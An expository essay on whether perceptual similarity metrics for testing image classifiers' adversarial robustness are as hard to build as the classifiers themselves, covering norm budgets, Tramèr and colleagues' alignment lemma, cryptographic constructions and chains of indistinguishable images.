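# Perceptual similarity metrics and adversarial robustness: is judging whether two images look alike as hard as classifying them?

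## Adversarial examples and what it means for two images to look the same

A perceptual similarity metric is a function that takes two images and returns a number for how alike they look to a person. Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Robustness research needs a measure of similarity because an altered image only exposes a fault in a model if it still shows what it showed before. For example, if an attacker repaints a photograph of a cat until it shows a dog, "dog" is the correct answer.

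People can judge which alterations leave a picture looking the same, but asking them is slow and expensive, so researchers nearly always use a formula instead. They disagree about whether any formula could match people's judgements without already being able to recognise what is in the picture, which is the ability being tested.

### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents the picture as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour image, each scaled to between 0 and 1. If $x$ is this list and $d$ is its length, the classifier is a function $f$ from $\mathbb{R}^d$ to the labels $\{1,\dots,C\}$. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. Research in this field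 often uses three test collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that made $f(x+r)=l$ while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search worked on every sample they tried. In one set of pictures, the well-known network AlexNet labelled every altered image "ostrich", though a person can hardly see what changed.

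These changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise of the same size. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Changes about one sixteenth as large, but chosen by the search, reduced accuracy to zero.

### From the true label to a bounded change

To call the network's answer wrong, one needs a right answer to compare it with. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write this down as a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, an ideal source that assigns every possible input its true label, or the symbol $\bot$ if the input has no valid label (a scribble that is no digit at all, say). In its broadest sense an adversarial example is then any input $x^*$ that an attacker builds so that

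$$f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*).$$

This definition does not refer to an original image or a small change. It captures what people care about, but it is very hard to use because nobody has $\mathcal{O}$ as code. Anyone who did would use it instead of the classifier. In practice the oracle is a panel of people. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as having changed the true label when more than 70% of their human labellers agreed on a new one. Human labelling is feasible for a few hundred images, but not inside an automatic search, which may try an enormous number of candidates for a single picture.

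So researchers relaxed the definition. They start from an image $x$ whose true label $y$ is known and which the model gets right, and they let the attacker make only "small" changes, of size at most $\varepsilon$. An input $x^*$ now counts as adversarial if

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x^*-x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this a sensitivity adversarial example. The formula can omit the oracle only because we assume that $\mathcal{O}(x^*)=\mathcal{O}(x)$ for every change within the limit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) acknowledge this substitution in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where they describe training on such inputs with the human labeller replaced by "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

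Copying the original picture's label to the changed picture can produce a wrong label. If a change within the limit moves the picture into another class and the model's answer stays the same, the model is now wrong, but its answer does not count as an error under the relaxed definition. Such a picture is called an invariance adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues show an MNIST "3" that becomes a "5" when 20 pixels change.

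### Measuring the change

"Small" needs a distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the ones in wide use, all from the family of $\ell_p$ norms. For two images $x$ and $x'$:

- $\ell_0$ counts the pixels that differ, whatever the size of the difference.
- $\ell_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}$.
- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |x_i-x'_i|$.

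The $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances between two images can differ greatly. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an $\ell_0$ distance of 784, an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.8 and an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under all three.

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the budget, and all the images within it form a norm ball around $x$. The norm and budget together make up the usual threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes the current standard budgets from RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard: 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for ImageNet. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets are fractions of 255 because an 8-bit image file stores 256 brightness levels, so 1/255 is the smallest step it can record. Goodfellow and colleagues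 argued that a sensible classifier should ignore any change too small for the file or the sensor to register. That is a good reason for a budget below 1/255, but a weaker one for a budget of 8/255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still gets right under the worst change in the ball:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\big].$$

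The label $y$ in this formula is the label of the original image. *RobustBlack* (2024) states the condition that justifies using it, which is that every input in the allowed set has $y$ as its true label, but the computation does not check this. Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly, so researchers estimate upper and lower bounds. A successful attack proves that an image is not safe, so testing with attacks gives an upper bound, but a weak attack makes the model look better than it is. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that the model's answer cannot change within a stated budget. *RobustBench* (2020) notes that this gives a lower bound, often a very pessimistic one. One certified defence, described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), adds Gaussian noise to the input and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often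 under that noise. Its proof covers an $\ell_2$ ball.

Adversarial training is the main way to raise robust accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, $S$ for the allowed changes, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside the ball if it leaves. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that even these worst-case images get the label $y$. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's catalogue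 at the 8/255 budget reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images.

Those gains are real for the perturbations in $S$. Mądry and colleagues write that they choose $S$ to capture "perceptual similarity", then use an $\ell_\infty$ ball and leave better notions of similarity to future research. Carlini and Wagner also concede that no distance perfectly measures human judgement. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still substitutes a norm for perceptual similarity. It introduces its subject with a picture of a panda and an altered copy that look identical to the human eye, then restates this in the next sentence as a very small $\|x-\tilde{x}\|$.

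### Indistinguishable, content-preserving, class-preserving

Part of the trouble is that "perceptually similar" has no single meaning. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, approached this from computer security, and asked what a real attacker would have to preserve. They distinguish five kinds of constraint:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect.
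- *Content-preserving perturbation*: the attacker receives an image and may change it visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing. A picture of a particular person must clearly remain a picture of that person.
- *Non-suspicious input*: the attacker may submit anything that would strike a person as a real input.
- *Content-constrained input*: the attacker may submit anything that carries the required content, such as a picture of a cat, but any cat will do.
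- *Unconstrained input*: the attacker may submit anything at all.

Only the indistinguishable and content-preserving cases compare an altered image with an original, so only they require judging whether two images look alike. Robust accuracy relies on a different assumption, that people would give both images the same label. Being indistinguishable, having the same content and having the same label are three separate relations.

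Two images are indistinguishable if a person cannot tell them apart under stated viewing conditions. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which shifts a brightness value by one step out of 255, too little for anyone to see.

A content-preserving change may be visible but leaves what the image shows intact. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture, add a border or re-film a television screen. Viewers notice these changes at once but don't mind, because they are still watching the same fight.

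A change to an image is class-preserving if people still give the image the same label. Replacing a photograph of one cat with one of a different cat on a different sofa is class-preserving if the classifier's only label for cats is "cat", even though none of the original content remains.

Images that nobody can tell apart will normally show the same content, and images with the same content will normally get the same label. The reverse doesn't hold in either case, as the examples of the boxing match and the second cat show. These relations also differ logically, which matters for any attempt to replace them with a distance. If A and B have the same label, and B and C do, then so do A and C. Indistinguishability doesn't carry over in this way, because a hundred steps, each too small to see, can add up to a change that anyone would see. It therefore behaves roughly like "closer than some threshold",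 which a distance can express, while labels divide images into classes with boundaries.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether two images are indistinguishable also depends on how much time the observer has and whether they are motivated to find a difference. Comparing two photographs after being told that one has been tampered with is a stricter test than scrolling past a photograph. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a test of the stricter kind, in which 26 volunteers saw each face photograph beside its altered copy and had to say which was altered, or that the two were the same. At a budget of 4/255, they failed to pick out the altered one 65% of the time, about what random choice among the three answers would produce.

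*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests class preservation by showing participants one image at a time and having them choose its category or answer "cannot tell". No participant sees two versions of the same picture, so they cannot compare an image with its original.

Pixel distances match none of the three relations well. A person will barely notice if a whole photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, but, as Gilmer and colleagues observe, the shift moves most images a long way in any $\ell_p$ norm. Images of different objects can also be close in pixel distance. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, drew a toy set of sports balls in pale grey on white, in which the basketball and the soccer ball lie within 0.11 of each other in $\ell_\infty$. They concluded that no norm is right for every task, and that every choice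 of norm and budget stands in for what one would like to capture, which they describe as "perceptibility and class change", two different properties.

### Perceptual similarity metrics and the forced-choice test

A perceptual similarity metric is meant to match human judgments of similarity better than raw pixel differences do. Older metrics are hand-designed, such as SSIM (the structural similarity index), which compares the luminance, contrast and structure of two images. Newer ones are learned, most notably LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which measures the distance between a neural network's internal features for the two images. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists both among the usual measures of how imperceptible an attack is, but cautions that they do not always match human vision.

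Researchers normally validate such a metric with a two-alternative forced choice. The best-known data come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018), which introduced LPIPS. People saw a reference patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, made with distortions such as blur, noise, compression, warping or the output of a neural network. They chose the version that looked closer to the reference, taking about three seconds per judgement. Given the same patches, the metric picks the version with the smaller distance from the reference.

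Scoring allows for disagreement between people. If four of five people prefer the left patch, a metric that also picks the left earns 80% of the credit for that example. A typical person, who picks left with probability 0.8, would earn 68% on average ($0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$). Averaged over all the test sets, Zhang and colleagues put human consistency at 73.9%, against 50% for a coin flip, so the range for distinguishing good metrics from bad ones is fairly narrow. The dataset, called BAPPS, holds about 484,000 judgements and is still in use. Both *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) and *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) test against it.

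The forced choice does not measure any of the three relations directly. A person has to choose even when both patches look identical to the reference, or when both are badly distorted. The answers rank the patches but don't show where a difference becomes visible, let alone where a label changes. People can also choose which features to compare. Zhang and colleagues raise the question of whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and they used small patches partly to keep the meaning of the picture from influencing the answers.

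They ran a second test as a check, and this one does bear on whether people can tell two images apart. People saw a reference patch and a distorted one for a second each, with a quarter-second gap between them, and said whether they were the same. Metrics that did well on the forced choice tended to do well here too, with a correlation of 0.928. But people got only a quick look at each patch, and the published rates imply that they called more than one in ten identical pairs different. People did not have to name what a patch showed in either test.

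A metric that scores well on these tests can be trusted somewhat to rank visible differences between small patches. But measuring robust accuracy requires a metric that identifies which changes keep the true label. A person can spot a difference between two pictures without knowing what either one shows, so a metric that approximates indistinguishability might not need labels. Class preservation, however, is defined by labels, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that agrees with them perfectly would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. It remains unclear which of the three relations an automatic metric approximates, and whether it can do so without being given the labels.

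## The argument that a faithful metric already solves the classification task

A distance that matched people's labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, according to an argument that rests on one definition and a short lemma. The idea behind both is that if every cat were nearer to every other cat than to anything else, one labelled photograph of a cat would be enough to recognise them all.

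### The definition and the lemma

A distance here is any function $\text{dist}$ that takes two images and returns a number. Tramèr and colleagues call it aligned with the labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$ if, for every image $x$ with $\mathcal{O}(x)=y$, and for all images $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $\mathcal{O}(x_1)=y$ and $\mathcal{O}(x_2)\neq y$,

$$\text{dist}(x,x_1) < \text{dist}(x,x_2).$$

So every image must be nearer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A single triple that breaks the inequality makes the distance misaligned. The definition applies to $\ell_p$ norms, LPIPS and any other score, because it does not require symmetry or the triangle inequality.

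In Lemma 4, they prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, a function $f$ with $f(x)=\mathcal{O}(x)$. They do this by showing how to build each function from the other.

Start with an aligned distance. Pick one reference image $\alpha_i$ from each class $i$, so that $\mathcal{O}(\alpha_i)=i$, and label a new image $x$ by its nearest reference:

$$f(x)=\arg\min_i\ \text{dist}(x,\alpha_i).$$

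Let $y$ be the true label of $x$. The reference $\alpha_y$ has that label, and every other reference $\alpha_j$ has a different one. Substituting $x_1=\alpha_y$ and $x_2=\alpha_j$ into the definition gives $\text{dist}(x,\alpha_y)<\text{dist}(x,\alpha_j)$ for every $j\neq y$. The nearest reference is therefore $\alpha_y$, so $f(x)=y$. This holds for any choice of reference image from each class, even an atypical one.

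Now suppose we have a perfect classifier $f$. We define the distance between two images as 0 if $f$ gives them the same label and 1 if it gives them different labels. Because $f$ is never wrong, images of the same class are at distance 0 and images of different classes are at distance 1. Since $0<1$, this distance is aligned.

The published proof of the first direction is longer, and one of its steps can fail. Tramèr and colleagues take a sequence of same-class images at growing distances from $x$ and a sequence of other-class images at shrinking distances, and conclude that the second limit is strictly larger than the first. But same-class distances of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... and other-class distances of 3/2, 4/3, 5/4, ... satisfy the definition, and both sequences tend to 1. This doesn't affect the lemma, because the nearest-reference rule compares only a handful of actual images.

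The argument doesn't settle how to treat inputs with no valid label, which are marked $\bot$. For the classifier to recognise them, $\bot$ has to count as one more class with its own reference image. In a digit task, a scribble, a screen of static and a photograph of a car would then all have to be nearer to one another than to any digit, which is an odd requirement for a similarity metric. If $\bot$ doesn't count as a class, the classifier is guaranteed to be right only on inputs that have a label.

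### A worked example with three classes

Take the classes cat, dog and boat, with one reference photograph for each. The distances are invented.

| New image | To the cat reference | To the dog reference | To the boat reference | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat asleep in a box | 2 | 7 | 4 | cat |
| A wet dog | 8 | 6 | 9 | dog |
| A rowing boat in fog | 5 | 10 | 1 | boat |

The smallest number in each row gives the right label. This could change with a distance that weights backgrounds heavily, if the dog in the reference photograph is also sitting in a box. The sleeping cat might then be at distance 7 from the cat reference and 5 from the dog reference. The rule would return "dog", and the three photographs would violate the inequality. Any mistake by the nearest-reference rule proves misalignment in this way, but a run of correct answers doesn't prove alignment, because the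 definition covers every image.

The table also shows that an aligned distance does not provide a common budget. The wet dog is at distance 6 from another dog, while the sleeping cat is only 4 from a boat. Any $\varepsilon$ large enough to include both dogs also lets an attacker turn the cat into a boat. Alignment ranks images separately from each starting point, so even a perfectly aligned distance might need a different budget for every image.

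The common norms are far from aligned. Tramèr and colleagues cover the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an $\ell_2$ size of 19, and show that random noise of the same size leaves the bird visible. They then analyze how misalignment affects a robustness test. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest image with a different valid label. If the distance is misaligned at $x$ because of such an image, some image of the same class lies at least that far away. If the test's budget is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model can pass and still misclassify that same-class image. If the budget is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the ball of that radius around $x$ contains an image of another class, and a model that gives one answer throughout the ball misclassifies it. No budget avoids both failures, and their human study on MNIST found images whose class had changed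 within budgets that researchers had used.

### Circularity, and whether learning a distance gets round it

Nobody is proposing to build a perfect distance. Gilmer and colleagues had raised a more practical objection two years before the lemma. They wanted automatic approximations of "indistinguishable" and "content-preserving" that security researchers could use, ideally a single scale running from invisible changes to changes that start to destroy the content. But they noted that some of the best measures of content similarity rely on deep neural networks, and cited the paper that introduced LPIPS. Such a measure would depend on the same kind of model whose robustness it was partly meant to test.

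Unlike the lemma, this objection covers imperfect metrics, but it is weaker because it depends on which tools happen to exist. The metric and the classifier may share faults. If the network inside the metric reacts to the same faint patterns that fool the classifier, the metric will measure a large change where a person sees none. The altered image will then fall outside the budget, and the test will exclude the inputs it was meant to find. The opposite fault would let in images that people find plainly different.

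Researchers can avoid this circularity by having people judge the images used in the test. Agreement with people on blurred or compressed patches is weaker support for a metric, because an attack can change images in ways that blurring and compression don't. Gilmer and colleagues also suggest an approach that needs no distance. Researchers would list families of changes that people accept as content-preserving, train on some of them, and test on the rest.

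A similar argument took place on the forum LessWrong under the title *distance functions are hard*. The opening post argued that people who reduce a problem to finding the right distance function have probably reduced it in the wrong direction, because finding that function involves whatever made the original problem hard. One case it gave was proving that a model has no adversarial examples, which requires a formal definition of a small change that somehow captures what the image is about.

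A commenter objected that distances learned from photographs of faces already work well in face recognition, so the real lesson was that "hardcoding is brittle". Another commenter thought that specifying a good distance was not much easier than specifying a good training objective. The post's writer then narrowed the claim, agreeing that learned distances are a practical solution to some problems but saying that the difficulty lies in specifying one fully, which a formal proof of robustness seems to need. Somebody replied that a perfectly accurate classifier "would also do the job", which restates the second half of Lemma 4.

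The face example supports the lemma more than it undermines it. A face recognition system of this kind typically learns from photographs that somebody has already sorted by person, and it identifies a new face by finding the nearest stored one. Its distance is therefore a face classifier, with a classifier's error rate. Learning the distance removes the need to write its formula by hand, but doesn't make it easier to get right than the recognition task.

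### Hard in what sense

"As hard as" in Lemma 4 means each function can be built from the other with little extra computation. Labelling an image takes $C$ distance computations, and computing the 0/1 distance takes two classifications. The lemma puts no lower bound on computing time. If a classification task is easy, an aligned distance for it is also easy to compute.

The lemma also doesn't cover distances that are only nearly aligned, but a rough version for them is simple to work out. Suppose that, for every pair of classes, the inequality fails for at most a fraction $\eta$ of randomly drawn triples. The nearest-reference rule errs only if at least one of the $C-1$ wrong references is as close as the right one, or closer, so with randomly drawn references its average error is at most $(C-1)\eta$. With ten classes and $\eta=1\%$, the error is at most 9%, so the distance still gives a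 decent classifier. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the same $\eta$, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

Results about computing time come from cryptography. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) outlines a construction from earlier research. It starts with a two-class problem on strings of bits that no efficient program can learn. It encodes each string with an error-correcting code, which allows the original to be recovered even after a few bits have flipped, and appends one more bit that states the class. Classifying these inputs is trivial, because a program can read the last bit. But an attacker can flip that bit, which changes the input by a Hamming distance of only 1 (the number of positions where two strings differ). A robust classifier therefore has to ignore the last bit and work out the class from the encoded string, which by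 assumption no efficient program can do.

This example refutes the looser claim that any metric fit for testing robustness must already solve the classification task. The code corrects a few flipped bits, so they never change the true class, and a small Hamming distance is a sound rule for which changes to allow. Computing that distance only requires counting the bits that differ, even when classifying the altered inputs is infeasible. The example doesn't contradict Lemma 4, because Hamming distance is not aligned in this task, where two inputs of the same class can encode very different strings.

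The new result of Döttling and colleagues is about a metric that the defender doesn't know in advance. They motivate it with pictures, where an unnoticeable change might alter a few pixels or slightly shift or rotate the image, and no single metric captures all of these changes exactly. In the simplest version of their construction, an input consists of three encryptions of its class, made with three different and very large keys. Each possible metric protects two of the encryptions and lets the attacker replace the remaining one.

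If the model has room for only one key, its builder needs to know the metric to choose a key that decrypts a protected part. An attacker who can choose the metric after training will pick one that leaves the part this key decrypts unprotected, and will replace that part with an encryption of the wrong class. A model with room for all three keys can decrypt all three parts and take a majority vote, which is safe under every metric in the family.

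In the general version, with $n$ parts and a size parameter $\ell$, a model of size $\ell$ is enough when the metric is known, and a model of size $n\ell$ is enough for any metric in the family. An efficient attacker who may choose the metric after the classifier is fixed fools every efficient classifier smaller than $n\ell/2$. The task is artificial, so these sizes don't carry over to photographs. The result still shows that uncertainty about the metric can make robustness require a larger model, even if every candidate metric is easy to compute.

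Another reason difficulty alone doesn't rule out a perceptual metric is that even a very slow one could still be useful for testing something faster. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, had already given the oracle its own distance, and they anticipated the objection that if the oracle were easy to model, nobody would need to train a classifier. They replied that oracles do exist in many security applications, and that people use learned classifiers because they are faster. For example, one can find out whether a PDF file is malicious by opening it in a virtual machine and observing what it does. This takes too long for routine screening but is fine for checking a few thousand test cases.

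### What a robustness test needs from a distance

The definition of alignment orders all images, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other. A robustness test needs much less. For each test image $x$ it needs a budget such that

$$\text{dist}(x,x')\le\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathcal{O}(x')=\mathcal{O}(x).$$

This doesn't depend on whether two images of unrelated cats are nearer to each other than to an image of a boat. Combining such a rule with labelled test images does give a classifier, but it only works inside the balls around those images. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter described ordinary small-change attacks as a search for inputs on which a deep network and a nearest-neighbour model give different answers. The nearest-neighbour model is poor in general but accurate very close to labelled images.

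The larger the budget, therefore, the more of the classification task the metric has to solve. With a tiny budget, it solves almost none of it. If the balls could grow to cover every image that people can label, without including any from the wrong class, the result would again be a perfect classifier. Lemma 4 describes that extreme, which is far from what small budgets require.

An aligned metric also need not measure how alike two images look. The 0/1 distance between any two images of cats is zero, so an attacker can replace one with any other without moving any distance. Robust accuracy for each class would then be 100% if the model labels every possible image of that class correctly, and 0% if it gets a single one wrong.

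A single distance also can't be aligned with every set of labels. For example, with a red square, a red circle and a blue square, an aligned distance has to put the red square nearer to the red circle if the task is to name the colour, but nearer to the blue square if the task is to name the shape. People can sort the same pictures either way, so if there is a single scale of how alike two pictures look, it must be misaligned for at least one of these tasks. A metric can therefore be faithful to people's judgements of likeness and still not meet the definition, in which case the lemma doesn't apply to it.

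There is good evidence that a measure of visible difference can do without class labels. Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data*, trained a network to remove noise from ImageNet photographs, with no class labels and no human ratings, and derived a distance from it. Roughly, two images are far apart if the denoiser makes different errors around them. In symbols,

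$$\text{IEM}(x_1,x_2,\Gamma)=\Big(\int_0^{\Gamma}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla\log p_\gamma(\gamma x_1+w_\gamma)-\nabla\log p_\gamma(\gamma x_2+w_\gamma)\big\|^2\,d\gamma\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $w_\gamma$ is Gaussian noise, $p_\gamma$ is the probability density of noisy photographs, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the image relative to the noise. The trained denoiser supplies the gradient, which points towards more probable images. On three standard collections of distorted photographs, the distance ranked images about as well as metrics trained on human ratings.

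The formula did badly on a fourth collection, of textures such as leaves and brick walls, where people are expected to judge two different patches of the same wall as more alike than a clean patch and its blurred copy. A variant of the formula did well on textures but badly on the other three collections. Ohayon and colleagues got one distance to do well on all four only by fitting part of the formula to human data. So a formula can measure one kind of similarity well without labels or ratings, but someone still has to choose which kind.

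The same paper gives a small example in which such a distance is far from aligned. The data form two clusters, and points in one cluster are nearer to points in the other than to points in the empty space between them. If each cluster is a class and the border runs midway between them, a point just on the first cluster's side of the border has the same label as that cluster but is farther from it than points in the second cluster, which have a different label.

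### Chains of indistinguishable images

A perfect detector of visible differences would still not be a safe way to carry labels from one image to the next. Write $x\approx x'$ if people cannot tell $x$ and $x'$ apart, and suppose that

$$x_0\approx x_1\approx x_2\approx\dots\approx x_n,$$

where $x_0$ shows a cat and $x_n$ shows a dog. If every neighbouring pair had the same label, $x_0$ and $x_n$ would have the same label too, and they don't. So at least one neighbouring pair has two different labels, although nobody can tell the two images apart.

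Chains like this are easy to make. An 8-bit photograph of a cat can be turned into one of a dog, of the same size, in at most 255 steps, with each step moving every pixel value one brightness level towards its value in the dog photograph. No step is larger than the lowest-bit change that Carlini and Wagner used, which is too small to see.

Halfway from the cat to the dog, the picture looks like a double exposure, and the oracle may answer $\bot$. The "cat" and "dog" labels then no longer share a border, but "cat" now borders "no valid label". If the oracle is a panel of people, the position of that border depends on the agreement threshold chosen. The share who answer "cat" presumably falls gradually, so under a rule that requires more than 70% agreement, the label disappears at a step where the picture doesn't visibly change.

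A perfect classifier has to change its answer at the border, between two images that look the same and are very close in every norm. Under the usual, relaxed definition, the second image is an adversarial example, even though the classifier is right about both. A model can avoid separating indistinguishable images only by giving the whole chain one label. Wang and colleagues observe that a classifier which always returns the same answer is robust in their sense but useless.

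They also point out that most earlier definitions of adversarial examples rely on the unstated assumption that two images close enough in the oracle's distance have the same true label with probability 1. That assumption fails if images on both sides of a border between labels occur with some probability and lie closer together than the threshold. Their own general definition avoids the assumption by separately requiring the two true labels to agree. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar assumption when they call indistinguishable changes "axiomatically content-preserving". This is reasonable for one change to one clear photograph, but it can't hold for every pair of indistinguishable images if content must also stay the same over a series of such changes.

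This problem has a limited effect on everyday testing, because most test photographs are clear examples of their class and are probably many invisible steps from any class border. A perturbation budget of one such step would affect only images that were already borderline. If the budget allows many steps, it needs to be checked against people's labels.

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, bases a theory of this problem on a definition by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Two inputs are indiscriminable to a person at a given time if the person cannot then activate the knowledge that they are distinct. Kamberov calls such inputs Doppelgängers. One of his examples is a pair of cat pictures that most people cannot tell apart but that the network MobileNetV2 labels "persian" and "tabby".

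His clearest example of a chain comes from Weber's law, the finding that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is proportional to its strength. With a constant of 10%, people cannot tell a light of strength 100 from one of 109, or 109 from 119, but they can tell 100 from 119. Eight unnoticeable steps can double the strength. Any division of the scale into "dim" and "bright" must therefore separate some pair that nobody can tell apart. *Golyadkin's Torment* (Kamberov, 2024), an earlier and longer report, uses a symbol for two inputs joined by a chain that comes from the Greek word for heap, after the ancient puzzle about how many grains one can remove before a heap stops being a heap. It also cites experiments from 1875 in which the range of pitches that people could not tell apart depended on the pitch, so a fixed threshold in frequency would not have matched their hearing.

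Kamberov calls a classification problem well defined if some classifier uses all of its labels and never separates a pair of Doppelgängers. He proves that such a classifier exists exactly when the inputs fall into at least as many groups as there are labels, where two inputs belong to the same group if a chain joins them. Otherwise, he writes, "no amount of 'robust training'" can help. By this standard almost no image task is well defined. If a one-level step is always invisible, the 255-step chain puts all 8-bit images of a given size into one group. Since people can classify photographs, the standard seems too strict for images.

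He also proves a link between robustness and accuracy. Suppose the problem is well defined and every input's set of Doppelgängers makes up at least 1% of its class. If a classifier gets more than 99% of every class right, its mistakes are too few to fill a whole set, so every misclassified input has a correctly labelled Doppelgänger. Removing these adversarial pairs is then equivalent to removing the classifier's errors. But the images indistinguishable from one particular photograph of a cat are a minute fraction of all cat images, so the accuracy required would be extremely close to 100%.

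Most relevant to metrics is the distance that Kamberov builds from indiscriminability alone. Let $d_\infty(x,y)$ be the number of steps in the shortest chain from $x$ to $y$, or infinity if no chain joins them, and set

$$d_w(x,y)=\frac{d_\infty(x,y)}{1+d_\infty(x,y)}.$$

An image is at distance 0 from itself, 1/2 from its Doppelgängers, 2/3 from images two steps away, and 1 from any image that no chain of Doppelgängers connects to it. Building this distance requires knowing which pairs of images people can tell apart, but it doesn't require class labels. The distance is a metric and, in a sense, completely faithful to perception.

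It is also misaligned whenever a chain joins two classes. Where the classes meet, two neighbouring images, one labelled "cat" and the other "dog", are at distance 1/2. Alignment would require every other cat to be less than 1/2 from the borderline cat, but no other image is that close. So if small steps add up to a change of class, as is usually assumed, no distance can both count invisible steps correctly and be aligned. Lemma 4 shows that alignment amounts to classification, but it has no bearing on whether a distance counts invisible steps correctly.

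The two could agree only if any two images joined by a chain were themselves indistinguishable. Kamberov also describes this case, in which his distance is 0 for images that people cannot tell apart and 1 for all others. The 0/1 distance in the proof of Lemma 4 has the same form, but it is 0 for images with the same label. The two distances are therefore equal only if people cannot tell apart any two images that share a label, such as two images of cats.

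## The case for small norm bounds

Defenders of pixel-distance bounds argue that a robustness test only needs altered images to keep the original's label, and that a small enough norm ball around the original ensures this without a definition of perception. For example, a clear photograph of a truck still shows a truck if no pixel value changes by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255.

### Spreading labels to nearby images

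Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written version of a lecture to security researchers, explains why evaluations use a norm ball. Ideally one would test a classifier on every possible input, but people have labelled only the images in the dataset. The tester therefore copies each label to nearby images, which Goodfellow calls propagating labels. The norm ball sets how far from the original image the label is copied, and a computer can then complete the evaluation without more human labelling.

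Goodfellow wants $\varepsilon$ to be as large as possible without changing an image's true class, because a larger ball tests the model on more of the input space. He calls it a "common misconception" that perturbations should be small so as to be imperceptible. He also writes that a good model of human perceptual distance is not the goal, unless it helps to label more images or to describe a real threat. He only needs a rule that works close to labelled images, so Lemma 4 is not much of a problem for him.

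He judges norms by the same standard. Among MNIST digits (leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s), the closest pair with different labels was a 4 and a 9, at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left another 4 readable but moved it by 4.8 in $\ell_2$. An $\ell_2$ bound large enough to include the noisy 4 is therefore also large enough to turn a 4 into a 9. In $\ell_\infty$, the noisy 4 moved by only 0.3, less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits. An $\ell_\infty$ bound prevents an attacker from concentrating the change in a few pixels, which is how one would erase a stroke or draw a new one.

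This comparison covers only images in the dataset. An attacker can also build images that lie between them, and some of those change the label at a smaller distance from the original.

### A bound that anyone can check

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defends norm bounds on the grounds that a claim of robustness should be refutable by experiment. If a defence comes with no stated limit on the attacker, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, for example by replacing the whole image. If its builders claim robustness to $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5, a single misclassified image at distance 1.4 from the original refutes the claim, but one at distance 3 does not.

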